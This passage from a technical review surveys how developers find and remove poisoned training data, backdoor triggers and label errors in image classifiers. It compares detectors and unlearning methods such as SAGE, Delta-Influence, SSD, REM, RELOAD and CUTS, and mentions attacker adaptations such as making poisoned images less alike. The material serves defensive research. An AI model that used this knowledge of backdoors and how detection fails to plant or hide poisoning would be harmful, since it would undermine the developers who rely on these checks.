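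Healed accuracy also matters if the developer wants to use the retrained model to find the remaining errors. If the model has memorised a missed error, such as a frog labelled as a lorry, it will predict that label, so comparing its predictions with its training labels won't reveal the mistake.

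## Finding the missed samples and then retraining

Retraining failed in Goel and colleagues' experiments because the missed samples stayed in the retain set. An obvious fix is to find them. If the developer identified the other 400 poisoned images, retraining would be the right standard again. The search needn't be perfect, because a handful of leftover poisoned images may be too few to restore the backdoor. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on poisoned text summarisers, takes this approach for granted, treating retraining without the detected samples as the upper limit on how far a model can recover.

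The approach is most promising when the corrupted samples share a pattern. The pattern makes even a few missed samples dangerous, but a detector can also use it to find them.

Goel and colleagues expected this reply. They assume that developers already run detectors on their data, and they argue that retraining after each discovery would be too expensive. That objection is about cost, not whether the approach works. But they also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that a small set of known corrupted samples can be used to find the rest.

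### Starting from known samples

The most direct approach is to look for training images that resemble the known poisoned ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this on CIFAR-10 with only 22 verified images: two poisoned ones and two clean ones from each class. They first trained a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, then used it to turn every CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers, called features. Each verified image *j* gets a weight that depends on its similarity to the image *x* under inspection:

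*w*ⱼ = exp(τ · similarity of *x* and *j*)

suspicion of *x* = (sum of *w*ⱼ over the verified poisoned images) ÷ (sum of *w*ⱼ over all verified images)

The setting τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes any image with a suspicion of at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three targeted poisoning attacks. Each attack used 500 slightly altered but correctly labelled images to make a model misclassify one test image. In every CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and it also removed 0.5% to 1% of the clean images (270 to 510). After retraining, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials.

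However, these attacks are fairly easy to disrupt. In one setting, a rival detector found only about 65 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. So the low success rates after SAGE don't prove that finding nearly all the samples was necessary.

SAGE did less well against four backdoors that also keep the labels correct. Their triggers worked on 90% to 94% of test images before the defence and on 13% to 46% afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the 250 poisoned images in a single-target attack, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

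### Starting from a wrong answer

A developer may notice a wrong answer before finding any bad training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training image contributed to that answer. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the model's error on *x* with respect to its weights, and let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, which describes its curvature. For a test image *t* with the wrong label that the model gave it, the influence of training image *i* is

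*g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*i*)

written here so that a positive score means that the training image supports the wrong answer. For a deep network, *H* is far too large to calculate exactly, and the usual approximations often give high scores to clean images.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, look at how the scores change instead:

1. They score every training image for its influence on one wrong answer.
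2. They give the test image a random label, alter the picture by, for example, blurring or rotating it, and calculate the scores again.
3. They repeat this with several alterations. The influence of poisoned images tends to collapse each time, while the scores of clean images change less or in no consistent direction.
4. They flag the training images whose influence collapses under nearly all the alterations, then retrain without them.

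The table gives results for a trigger patch, a "frequency trigger" (a faint pattern spread over the whole image), and Witches' Brew (a form of targeted poisoning). The last column is calculated from the published precision, the proportion of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Share found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trigger patch | 500 | 99.1% | about 4.7% |
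| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 100% | about 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | about 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100, trigger patch | 350 | 96.9% | about 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 100% | about 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | about 7.3% |

Retraining brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The next best detectors managed this in three.

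The Witches' Brew attack shows that the discovery rate can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that the method found reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images did nearly all the damage. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first run also removed about 2,800 clean images and the second removed none, so some of the benefit may have come from deleting clean images that supported the wrong answer. The second run still shows that removing most of the poisoned images can fail to stop the attack.

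Tracing influence from a known training sample was less reliable. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it found 8.4% of the poisoned images, and retraining left the attack fully effective. On CIFAR-100, it found 84% and retraining worked. Li and colleagues explain that each poisoned image may have little effect on the others, even if together they have a large effect on the target. If the attack uses a trigger patch, it hardly matters whether the developer starts with a poisoned image or a wrong answer, because the poisoned image shows the developer the patch, and any new picture with the patch will produce a wrong answer to trace.

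### Starting from suspicious labels

Confident learning looks for label errors without needing any known examples. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each label with the predictions of models that did not train on that image:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class *j*, set a threshold *t*ⱼ equal to the average probability of *j* among the images labelled *j*.
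3. If an image has a different label but its probability of being *j* is at least *t*ⱼ, count it as a likely *j*. If it passes several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Remove the images whose likely class differs from their label, and retrain on the rest.

Suppose the model gives images labelled "frog" an average 80% probability of being frogs. A frog labelled "lorry" would be flagged if the model gave it an 85% probability of being a frog. A separate threshold for each class helps because a model may be more confident about some classes than others.

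This suits random label swaps, because the models train on many correctly labelled frogs and so should predict "frog" for a mislabelled one. It should fail on the trigger patch. With five parts, each model would train on about 400 of the 500 patched images, learn the backdoor, and confidently predict the false label "aeroplane" for a patched ship.

Goel and colleagues' interclass confusion is also difficult to deal with, because the developer can't tell from the labels alone which cats and dogs are mislabelled. If inspectors find 1,000 of the swapped images, the developer can solve this by correcting their labels, training a cat-and-dog classifier on those images, and using it to check the other 9,000.

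Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every error under certain conditions. They assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on an image's true class, which would be false if annotators mislabeled only dark pictures of cats. The models' probabilities are also imperfect, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes two resulting failures: the true class may fall short of its threshold, or another class may pass its own and take the true class's place.

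Real label errors can also be common and unevenly spread. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a collection of 400,000 scanned documents and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. They checked the labels against written definitions of the 16 categories, which the original release lacked. Confident learning instead judges each label only by models trained on the other labels, so it could miss errors that follow a consistent pattern.

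### Starting from training loss or internal activations

Networks often learn a simple trigger before they learn what ships look like, so poisoned images may have unusually low error early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, uses this low error to flag suspect images. Li and colleagues object that such methods have to track the model during training, so a developer who has only a finished classifier would need to start a new training run. Confusion Training, a related method, adds clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which make ordinary images hard to fit while the network can still fit the trigger.

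The spectral signatures method uses a trained network's activations, the numbers it calculates for each image just before the output layer. For each class, the method subtracts the average activations, finds the direction in which the remainders vary most, and flags the images that lie furthest along it. If the class contains poisoned images, that direction may separate them from the clean ones. But ordinary differences, such as those between close-ups and distant views, can cause more variation than the poison does. SPECTRE, a successor, rescales the activations to reduce this problem.

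In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first try to remove the ordinary variation among images. They match each image's features as closely as possible with a weighted average of 30 verified clean images with the same label, and keep only the difference. They then look for a class in which many of these differences point the same way, and flag the images that lie furthest in that direction.

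The table compares detectors on CIFAR-10 with 500 patched images. Li and colleagues tested the first three, and Yang and colleagues tested the last three. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Share found | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% | 59 | about 12,000 (24%) |
| Activation clustering (splits each class into two groups) | 94.9% | 26 | about 21,000 (43%) |
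| Delta-Influence | 99.1% | 5 | about 2,300 (4.7%) |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 26 | 25 (0.05%) |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% | 24 | 1,980 (4.0%) |
| SCR | 98.2% | 9 | 505 (1.0%) |

SPECTRE's result is better than it would otherwise have been because Yang and colleagues gave it the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned images. Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images in two of the twelve attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. SCR was more consistent. It found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and flagged nothing when the data were clean.

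Retraining after SCR reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the other two datasets. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left the rate at 94% on CIFAR-10, so the reduction depended on which images were removed. This is the best evidence that a developer can find the poison and then rely on retraining.

SCR needs a lot of verified clean data. Thirty images per class means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. It also assumes the attacker has a single target class, because it looks for one class that stands out from the others. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to later work.

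### The learning-theory limit

According to Goel and colleagues, whether a developer can use known corrupted samples to find the others depends on how many are known, how many dimensions the data has, and how complex the pattern is. They cite results in learning theory that suggest the task may be impossible with few known samples, many dimensions and a pattern that is hard to detect. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and in their main poisoning experiments the developer knows of at most 500 poisoned images.

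A simple version of the argument uses linear rules, which multiply each of the 3,072 values by a weight and compare the total with a threshold. For 3,073 suitably chosen images, some linear rule fits every possible way of dividing them into corrupted and clean. Suppose the data consist of these images in equal numbers, and an adversary decides by coin toss which are corrupted. A developer who knows the answer for 500 of them has learned nothing about the other 2,573, and will get half of those wrong on average. The expected error is

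½ · (1 − 500 / 3,073) ≈ 42%

which is little better than guessing. More flexible rules can fit even more divisions, so they need more examples.

The figure of 500 counts every poisoned image, so a developer who still has some to find knows of fewer. But it leaves out the clean images the developer has identified, which are also examples. Inspecting a random fifth of the images identifies about 9,900 of these.

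More importantly, the bound describes the worst case. It means that every detection method will fail on some pattern, not that it will fail on the pattern an attacker actually used. A fixed white patch is far simpler than an arbitrary linear rule. Suppose that any given pixel is pure white in one ordinary image in ten. The expected number of the 1,024 positions that are white in all of *m* known poisoned images by coincidence is

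1,024 · 0.1^*m*

which is about 10 for two images and 0.01 for five. Five known images would therefore be enough to identify the patch, provided the developer thought to look for a fixed white mark.

SAGE needed only two known poisoned images, even though the attacks were less visible than a patch. It avoids much of the problem by learning its features from another dataset and fitting nothing to the 22 verified images. The problem matters more when those features don't capture the trigger, which may be why one backdoor still worked on 46% of test images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about SAGE could try to make the poisoned images less similar to one another.

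When labels have been swapped at random, the known errors give almost no help in finding the rest, however many there are, because the errors have nothing in common. The developer has to rely on the swapped labels contradicting the correct ones, as confident learning does.

### Estimating how many samples are missing

A developer also needs to know when to stop searching. Suppose inspectors check 5,000 of 50,000 images, chosen at random, and find 50 corrupted ones. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 500 in the whole dataset. If *n* is the number inspected, *N* the size of the dataset and *p* the share found to be corrupted, the standard error of the estimated total is approximately

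*N* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · (1 − *n*/*N*)) ≈ 67

so a 95% interval runs from roughly 370 to 630. The discovery rate is 50 divided by the total, or about 10%, with a range of 8% to 14%. On average it equals the share of the dataset inspected. The inspection's real contribution is an estimate of how many corrupted images remain, here about 450.

The developer can use the same method to check a detector. If the developer removes the flagged images, inspects another 5,000 at random from the remaining 45,000 or so, and finds none corrupted, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 25 corrupted images remain. The developer can also hide half of the known corrupted samples from the detector and count how many of them it finds. If it finds 24 of 25, it has probably found most of the unknown ones too.

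These calculations assume that inspectors recognise every corrupted image they see. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered pixels but correct labels. If inspectors catch only 14% of corrupted images and find 50 in a tenth of the data, the full dataset would contain about 3,600. Without an estimate of how many inspectors miss, the result is better treated as a minimum.

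The calculation doesn't work when the samples come from a tip-off. Suppose someone reports a website that supplied 50 poisoned images. Those might be all the poisoned images in the dataset or 1% of them, because nobody knows what share of the total the informant could have seen. Hiding some of the 50 from a detector wouldn't help much either. The detector might recover them all because they came from the same website, and still miss images that the attacker placed elsewhere. To estimate how many remain, the developer would have to inspect a random sample of the rest of the data.

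### False positives

Even a low false-positive rate can remove a lot of good data when corruption is rare. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a 1% rate removes 495 clean ones, so about half of the deleted images are clean even if the detector finds all the poison. For label errors, it may be unclear which flags are false. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that human annotators showed no uncertainty about over 30% of the CIFAR-10 images that confident learning flagged.

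Losing clean images often has little effect on overall accuracy. In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR-10, the run that lost about 2,800 clean images scored 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for the run that lost none. Models retrained after SCR were within 0.3 points of models retrained with only the poisoned images removed. But the loss in accuracy can be larger in a single class. SCR's average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 2%, or nearly 1,000 images. If almost all of them came from the attacker's target class, as they should by design, that class lost around a fifth of its clean images. Accuracy on that class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when Yang and colleagues removed only the poison.

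Some detectors discard so much training data that retraining on the rest isn't worthwhile. Han and colleagues found that FLARE, another activation-based method, reduced the success rates of the four backdoors to 10% or less, but the retrained classifiers were only 46% to 55% accurate on ordinary images.

Retraining tolerates moderate mistakes in identifying corrupted data better than some of the faster methods do. Li and colleagues gave the images flagged by Delta-Influence to several unlearning methods. Retraining and fine-tuning removed the poison with little loss of accuracy. SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening also removed it, but lost much more accuracy because they work against whatever the model learned from the flagged images, including the clean ones, while retraining only leaves those images out.

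The best threshold for a detector therefore depends on the type of corruption. For a backdoor, deleting a few hundred extra clean images is usually worth it if that removes the last poisoned ones. For scattered label errors, each missed error does little harm, so there is less reason to delete clean images to catch it. Correcting flagged labels by hand would avoid deleting clean images, and a false alarm would waste only the time spent checking it.

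## Repairing the model from the samples already found

To remove a backdoor by retraining, a developer has to find nearly all the poisoned images. A different kind of repair might need only 100 of the 500, because all 500 teach the network the same rule. If the developer can use those 100 to locate the weights that store the rule, they can change those weights without finding the other 400.

Repairing the model tends to damage the other things it has learned unless developers also train it further on the retain set. They usually do, but that set still contains the other 400 corrupted images.

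### Shrinking the weights that store a backdoor

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Foster and colleagues published in 2023, does no further training at all. It first measures how much each weight matters to a set of images. For weight number *i* and a set *X*, the importance is approximately

*I*(*i*, *X*) = average over *X* of (change in the model's error per unit change in the weight)²

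SSD then divides the weight's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set:

ρ(*i*) = *I*(*i*, *F*) / *I*(*i*, *R*)

If ρ(*i*) exceeds a chosen threshold, SSD shrinks the weight by dividing it by an amount proportional to ρ(*i*). It leaves all other weights unchanged.

SSD uses the retain set only to measure each weight's importance, and missed poisoned images have little effect on these measurements. Suppose a weight matters only to patched images, and equally to all of them. At a discovery rate of 10%, every image in the forget set has the patch, compared with 450 of the 49,950 in the retain set. The weight's average importance is 111 times as high on the forget set, so it still stands out.

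In tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD restored corrected accuracy against the trigger patch with only 10% of the poisoned images in the forget set (50 images on CIFAR-10). It also worked on the PCam tissue scans when only a small share of the poisoned images had been found. This is the best evidence that a developer can remove a backdoor without finding most of the poison.

However, the repair lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.94 percentage points, from 90.5% to about 81.6%, and on CIFAR-100 by 3.25 points, averaged over the discovery rates. In the poisoning tests, retraining and the other methods in the benchmark left it roughly unchanged or slightly higher. A developer would have to decide whether closing the backdoor was worth about nine more errors per hundred ordinary pictures on CIFAR-10.

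With interclass confusion, SSD did nothing for the two confused classes and reduced accuracy on the others by 1.63 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.43 on CIFAR-100. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, while the confusion is spread over many. They compared the values of ρ in the two cases. A few weights had extreme values with the trigger patch, as high as about 800, but every value was below 200 with interclass confusion.

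On CIFAR-10, the interclass confusion test corrupted 5,000 images and the poisoning test only 500, which complicates the comparison. Corrupted images left in the retain set lower ρ, so a larger corruption gives less extreme values of ρ even if it depends on equally few weights. In the example above, ρ would be 11 instead of 111. But SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both corruptions covered 1% of the images, so the amount of corruption can't be the whole explanation.

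SSD can do even more damage when the samples in the forget set have nothing in common. Newatia and colleagues used it for ordinary deletion of a random 10% of CIFAR-100's training images. The network then classified only 1% of the remaining training images correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 96% after fine-tuning. No small group of weights is specific to randomly chosen images, so SSD presumably shrank weights that the whole network needed.

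### Stopping when the wrong answer disappears

Someone has to choose SSD's threshold, and a poor choice either leaves the backdoor in place or damages the model. Potion, which Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup published in 2024, chooses it automatically. It shrinks a few weights and measures how often the model still gives samples in the forget set their recorded, wrong labels. If that rate is above a preset limit, it shrinks more weights and measures again.

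This rule doesn't require the true labels. The model classifies nearly all the patched images as aeroplanes while the backdoor works, and that share drops abruptly once the backdoor stops working. The exact limit therefore matters little, as long as it is above the rate of random guessing and below the model's ordinary accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues set it at 20% for their ten-class datasets.

The same rule can damage the network when labels have been swapped at random. No small group of weights stores all the wrong labels, so Potion has to keep shrinking weights until the network can no longer reproduce them, and by then the network may have lost much of its general ability.

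### Keeping memorised errors in separate neurons

Example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a training method for dealing with isolated errors. It divides the neurons in each layer into a shared group and a memorisation group. Each image uses all the shared neurons but only a random selection of the memorisation neurons. This selection, called the image's mask, stays fixed throughout training. After training, the developer switches off the whole memorisation group.

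In the case of the frog labelled "lorry", the shared neurons also process thousands of correctly labelled frogs, which makes it hard for them to learn the exception. The neurons in this frog's mask process fewer other images, so the exception tends to end up there. The developer can then remove it by switching those neurons off, without anyone having to know that the label was wrong.

Schoepf and colleagues found that, across their three corruptions, a network trained this way had an average healed accuracy of 57% without any unlearning, compared with 35% for an ordinary network of the same size and 54% for retraining. Utility was about two points lower than in the ordinary network, because the finished model runs without some of the neurons it trained with.

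Example-tied dropout has no effect on the trigger patch. Hundreds of images with different masks all carry the patch, so the shared neurons learn it like any other useful feature. The developer also has to choose this method before training, usually before knowing that anything is wrong with the data.

### Redirection for erasing memory

Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to use the same idea on a network that has already been through ordinary training. The developer takes four steps:

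1. Add spare neurons with random weights to each layer.
2. Remove the known corruption from the original neurons, using only the forget set. Stop when the model gives the recorded, wrong labels to fewer than 20% of these samples.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the training data, including the forget set with its wrong labels. At the same time, keep pushing the original neurons away from those labels.
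4. Discard the spare neurons.

The second step damages the model, and the third repairs it. The developer deliberately trains on images known to be poisoned so that the spare neurons learn the corruption, which the developer can then throw away.

The objective for the third step compares the network's errors with those of a reference copy from before the training. Let *r* be the enlarged network's classification error on a training image, divided by the reference copy's error. Let *s* be the same ratio for the original neurons alone, on an image in the forget set. The training minimises

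(2/β) · (average of log(1 + *r*^β) over *D*) − (2/β) · (average of log(1 + *s*^β) over *F*)

where β is a positive setting, equal to 1 in the experiments. The first term falls as the enlarged network learns to give the recorded labels. The second rewards the original neurons for disagreeing with the wrong ones. For a patched ship labelled "aeroplane", the network can satisfy both terms only if the spare neurons supply the answer "aeroplane". (Schoepf and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which fits their description only if the training maximises it.)

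The second step uses the second term alone. It adapts NPO, the method that restored true facts in the language-model experiments of Rezaei and colleagues, with classification error in place of the probability of a word. When β is 1, the strength of the push on an image's error is proportional to

1 / (reference error + current error)

so it weakens as the error grows, as in the language-model version.

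### How the shared mask works

Every image passes through all the original neurons and some of the spare ones. Each image outside the forget set uses its own random fifth of the spare neurons, while the images in the forget set all use the same ones. Training repeatedly exposes these shared spare neurons to the patch and the label "aeroplane", so they become what Schoepf and colleagues call a channel for the corruption.

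The developer can't assign the missed images to this channel without knowing which they are. But random masks of this size overlap, so on average a fifth of the spare neurons that a missed image uses belong to the channel. These shared neurons already push the output towards "aeroplane", so the original neurons have less error to correct by relearning the backdoor. Schoepf and colleagues also tried an idealised version in which every corrupted image, found or not, had the shared mask. It did somewhat better than REM, so the partial overlap limits the method.

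The removal step has to come first. If the original neurons still had the backdoor, training would reuse it, which would put little pressure on the spare neurons to learn it.

Schoepf and colleagues tested the redirection on the trigger patch with half of the poisoned images found. Before the repair, the network gave 99% of patched images the attacker's label, "aeroplane". After five epochs, the original neurons alone gave that label to only about 10%, while the channel still reproduced the wrong answers when switched on. A correct classifier would also label about 10% as aeroplanes if a tenth of the patched images really showed them.

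When labels are swapped at random, the individual masks work as they do in example-tied dropout. The model can memorize a missed error in the spare neurons, so removing those neurons also removes the error. In three runs with half of the swapped labels found, REM's healed accuracy averaged about 77%. If REM corrected 90% of the errors the developer had found, it must also have corrected about 63% of those the developer had missed.

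### REM's results

The main comparison used the same half-capacity network, corruptions and discovery rates on CIFAR-10 as the tests of retraining. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Healed accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% |
| REM on a network trained with example-tied dropout | 83.26% | 88.05% |
| NPO | 64.84% | 87.59% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 56.97% | 88.00% |
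| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.08% | 90.69% |
| SCRUB | 47.09% | 90.71% |
| Bad Teacher | 46.17% | 90.23% |

REM repaired far more of the corrupted images than any method that started from the same network, and its utility matched the untreated model's. Schoepf and colleagues used the same settings for all three corruptions, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the type of corruption in advance.

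REM's advantage was smaller with a vision transformer on the house-number photographs. Its healed accuracy was 85% and its utility was 86.5%, compared with 80% and 83.4% for gradient ascent. Schoepf and colleagues had not expected gradient ascent to do so well, because researchers regarded it as a weak baseline and Goel and colleagues had left it out of their benchmark.

REM's headline result comes from a half-capacity network, and the method scores lower at full capacity. The main chart omits the full-capacity result because REM needs room for spare neurons, but an appendix table reports healed accuracy of 65.35% and utility of 91.33%. The combined score, the average product of the two, is 59.65, compared with 73.40 at half capacity. REM still came first among the full-capacity methods, ahead of NPO at 47.20.

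It is hard to know what the full-capacity version did. According to the paper, the spare neurons make up the difference between the reduced network and the full-sized one, so the full-capacity version would have none. Its score could therefore be lower because there was nowhere to redirect the corruption, or because larger networks tend to memorise more errors. The answer matters because a developer with a finished model will rarely have trained it at half size. A useful test would add spare neurons to a full-sized network and repeat all three corruptions.

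The network's reserved capacity may not need to be large. Schoepf and colleagues used example-tied dropout to train a network on Imagenette with 100 corrupted images, holding only 10% of its capacity in reserve. REM reached 77% healed accuracy, compared with 69% for SCRUB, the next best method.

### What redirection adds

Schoepf and colleagues also ran REM without parts of its third step. These versions started from the half-capacity network with ordinary training.

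| After removing the known corruption | Healed accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (NPO alone) | 64.84% | 87.59% |
| Train on the retain set and keep pushing against the wrong labels | 77.31% | 90.39% |
| Redirect, but stop pushing against the wrong labels | 78.94% | 90.55% |
| Redirect and keep pushing (REM) | 81.16% | 90.54% |

Training on the contaminated retain set while continuing to push against the wrong labels accounts for about 12 of the 16 points by which REM improves on NPO on average, and redirection adds the other four. These averages support a weaker claim than the REM paper's, which is that redirection is essential.

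This simpler version probably works because the found images act as counterexamples to the missed ones, as they did when SCRUB repaired the medical scans. SCRUB's final passes use only the retain set, which may be why it failed to remove the backdoor on CIFAR-10.

A developer who doesn't want to change the network's architecture could start with this simpler version. It would still be worth testing on the type of corruption at hand, because an average over three very different types could hide a failure on one of them.

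### Where each method fails

Schoepf and colleagues plotted each method's results against the discovery rate and the regularity of the corruption. Together with the benchmark of Goel and colleagues, the results give the following picture:

| Method | Works best on | Fails on | Likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB | Corruption that the developer has almost completely found | Trigger patches with many images missed | The missed images teach the backdoor again |
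| SSD and Potion | Trigger patches, even with few images found | Random swaps and interclass confusion | No small group of weights stores the errors |
| Gradient ascent | Trigger patches | Less regular corruption | Erasing scattered errors damages much of the network |
| Example-tied dropout | Random swaps, without any forget set | Trigger patches | The shared neurons learn the patch |
| REM | All three corruptions at half capacity | No sudden failure, but much weaker at full capacity | Unclear |

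Combining two methods doesn't necessarily cover the weaknesses of both. When Schoepf and colleagues applied SCRUB to a network trained with example-tied dropout, the trigger patch survived at low discovery rates. Potion still damaged the same kind of network when the corruption was less regular. NPO worked much better in combination with example-tied dropout, with 77.5% healed accuracy and 87% utility.

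Potion's severe damage to less regular tasks in the main results seems to depend on details of the set-up. When Schoepf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with masks a quarter of the size, Potion's utility rose from 53% to 86%. Potion doesn't use masks, so the original networks may also have differed between the two sets of runs.

Schoepf and colleagues argue that specialised methods are risky because the developer may not know what kind of corruption the data contains. This is less of a problem when people have inspected the forget set. Anyone who sees 100 pictures with the same white patch will know that the corruption has high regularity and could reasonably choose SSD. The argument is stronger for triggers that people can't see and for forget sets that mix several kinds of error.

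### Resetting weights and training again

RELOAD, for which Newatia and colleagues report success at 10% discovery, can work even if the developer has already deleted the known poisoned images. At the end of the original training, the developer saves the gradient of the total error on all the data. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients,

gradient on *F* = saved gradient on *D* − gradient on *R*

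and the developer can calculate the last term later from the retain set. This would help the hospital whose patient demands the deletion of a mislabelled scan.

RELOAD uses the difference both for its single step of gradient ascent and to choose which weights to reset. Each weight gets a "knowledge value":

(size of the weight's gradient on *F* + ε) / (size of its gradient on *D* + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights with the lowest values go back to fresh starting values before the final training on the retain set. The developer chooses what share of the weights to reset.

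Newatia and colleagues reason that a weight with a small gradient on the forget set already fits those images well, so it probably contains information about them. SSD follows nearly the opposite rule, shrinking the weights to which the forget set's error is most sensitive. SSD squares each image's gradient before averaging, while RELOAD adds the gradients and lets opposite ones cancel, so the rules aren't exact opposites. But they can still select quite different weights, so at least one method may work for some reason other than locating the backdoor.

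Much of the method's effect comes from the final training. Newatia and colleagues examined each stage of deleting the digit "8" from a classifier of house numbers. After the first step, the network still gave "8" the highest probability in the one example they checked. After the reset, it gave almost every image the same answer. Training on the remaining digits then restored its ability to recognize them without bringing back the "8".

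In that experiment, the remaining data contained no images labelled "8", whereas the poisoning tests left the missed images in the retain set. RELOAD's reported success in the poisoning tests is especially surprising because its results in the privacy experiments were so close to those of retraining. After it deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100's training images, its accuracy on them was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while no other method came closer than 13 points. A method that matches retraining this closely would normally learn the backdoor from the missed images too.

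If RELOAD succeeded only because the final training ended before the network had learned the backdoor, longer training on the same data would bring the backdoor back. Measuring the attack's success after each epoch would test this.

### Subtracting the corruption without the training data

REM and RELOAD both need the original training data, which a developer may no longer have. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair that needs only a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption. These can be new images. Their method, CUTS, has three steps:

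1. Fine-tune a copy of the faulty model on the new corrupted samples, which makes the fault worse.
2. Subtract the faulty model's weights from the copy's weights. The difference, τ, is roughly the direction in which the corruption moved the model.
3. Move the faulty model in the opposite direction.

If *w* stands for the faulty model's weights, the repaired weights are

*w* − α · τ

where α sets the size of the correction. The idea comes from task arithmetic, in which researchers add a skill to a model, or partly remove one, by adding or subtracting such a difference in weights. CUTS treats the corruption as a skill to remove.

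For a trigger patch, Mozafari and colleagues increase α from 0.05 towards 4 and stop when at most 1% of the new patched images receive the attacker's label. Random label errors have no single wrong answer to monitor, so for these the researchers find the images closest to each image in the network's internal features, and choose the α at which such neighbours most often receive the same predicted class. A penalty rules out models that achieve this agreement by assigning all images to a few classes. Neither procedure needs true labels.

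They tested the patch on CLIP, an image network pretrained on a large collection of captioned pictures. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 2%, 10% or 20% of the images poisoned, and made about 1,000 new patched images for the repair. Their score multiplies accuracy on ordinary images by the share of patched images not given the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model trained on clean data, while Potion averaged 54.5. With 10% or more of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, Potion removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy on ordinary images to about 10%.

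This score doesn't measure whether the model classifies patched images correctly. Mozafari and colleagues found that, as the correction grew, the internal features of patched CIFAR-10 images moved from a separate cluster into the clusters of the images' true classes. That is encouraging, but corrected accuracy would be a more direct test.

CUTS also did well on random label errors in CLIP. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, it raised accuracy on new images from 76.2% to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for a model trained on clean data. It was much less effective on networks trained from scratch, where it recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy on average. In the same CIFAR-10 test, it raised the accuracy of one such network, a ResNet-18, from 60.0% to only 65.8%, compared with 87.4% for the clean-data model. Mozafari and colleagues think that pretraining makes the directions for clean and corrupted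 learning easier to separate.

Rezaei and colleagues' language model had a similar advantage, since it had learned the true facts before the false ones. Mozafari and colleagues point out an even simpler repair for a developer who has kept the weights from before the corrupted training. The developer can move the faulty model's weights part of the way back towards the earlier ones and choose the point with the best accuracy on a validation set. In their tests with CLIP, the network fitted the clean images before the mislabelled ones along the path from the earlier weights to the faulty ones.

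The gains were smaller with real errors. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with many wrong labels, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. It used 1,000 images with random labels, although the real mistakes may well follow some pattern. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised accuracy to 71.6%. CUTS therefore makes most sense when correct labels are hard to get, because it needs only random labels, which anyone can assign.

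For backdoors, CUTS assumes more knowledge than the other methods, because the developer has to know the trigger to add it to new images. A developer who knows the trigger could instead add it to correctly labelled images and fine-tune the model on those. The main comparison doesn't test this option, since its fine-tuning baseline used clean images without the trigger, and the attack still worked every time after that fine-tuning.

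The developer with 100 known poisoned images could also use them directly in the first step of CUTS. The other 400 would then have no further influence on the repair, because CUTS never trains on the retain set.

### Limits of the evidence

All these results come from image classifiers, and most use a white patch in the corner as the trigger. If a simple pattern depends on few weights, as the evidence for SSD suggests, this is the easiest kind of backdoor to find in them. Ghosal and colleagues have used a design similar to example-tied dropout to stop language models from memorising text word for word, so there is some hope that REM could work on larger models. RELOAD also has a version for language models, but Newatia and colleagues tested it by deleting facts about fictional authors, with a complete list of what to delete. A language model in which only some of the poison had been found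 would be a much harder test.

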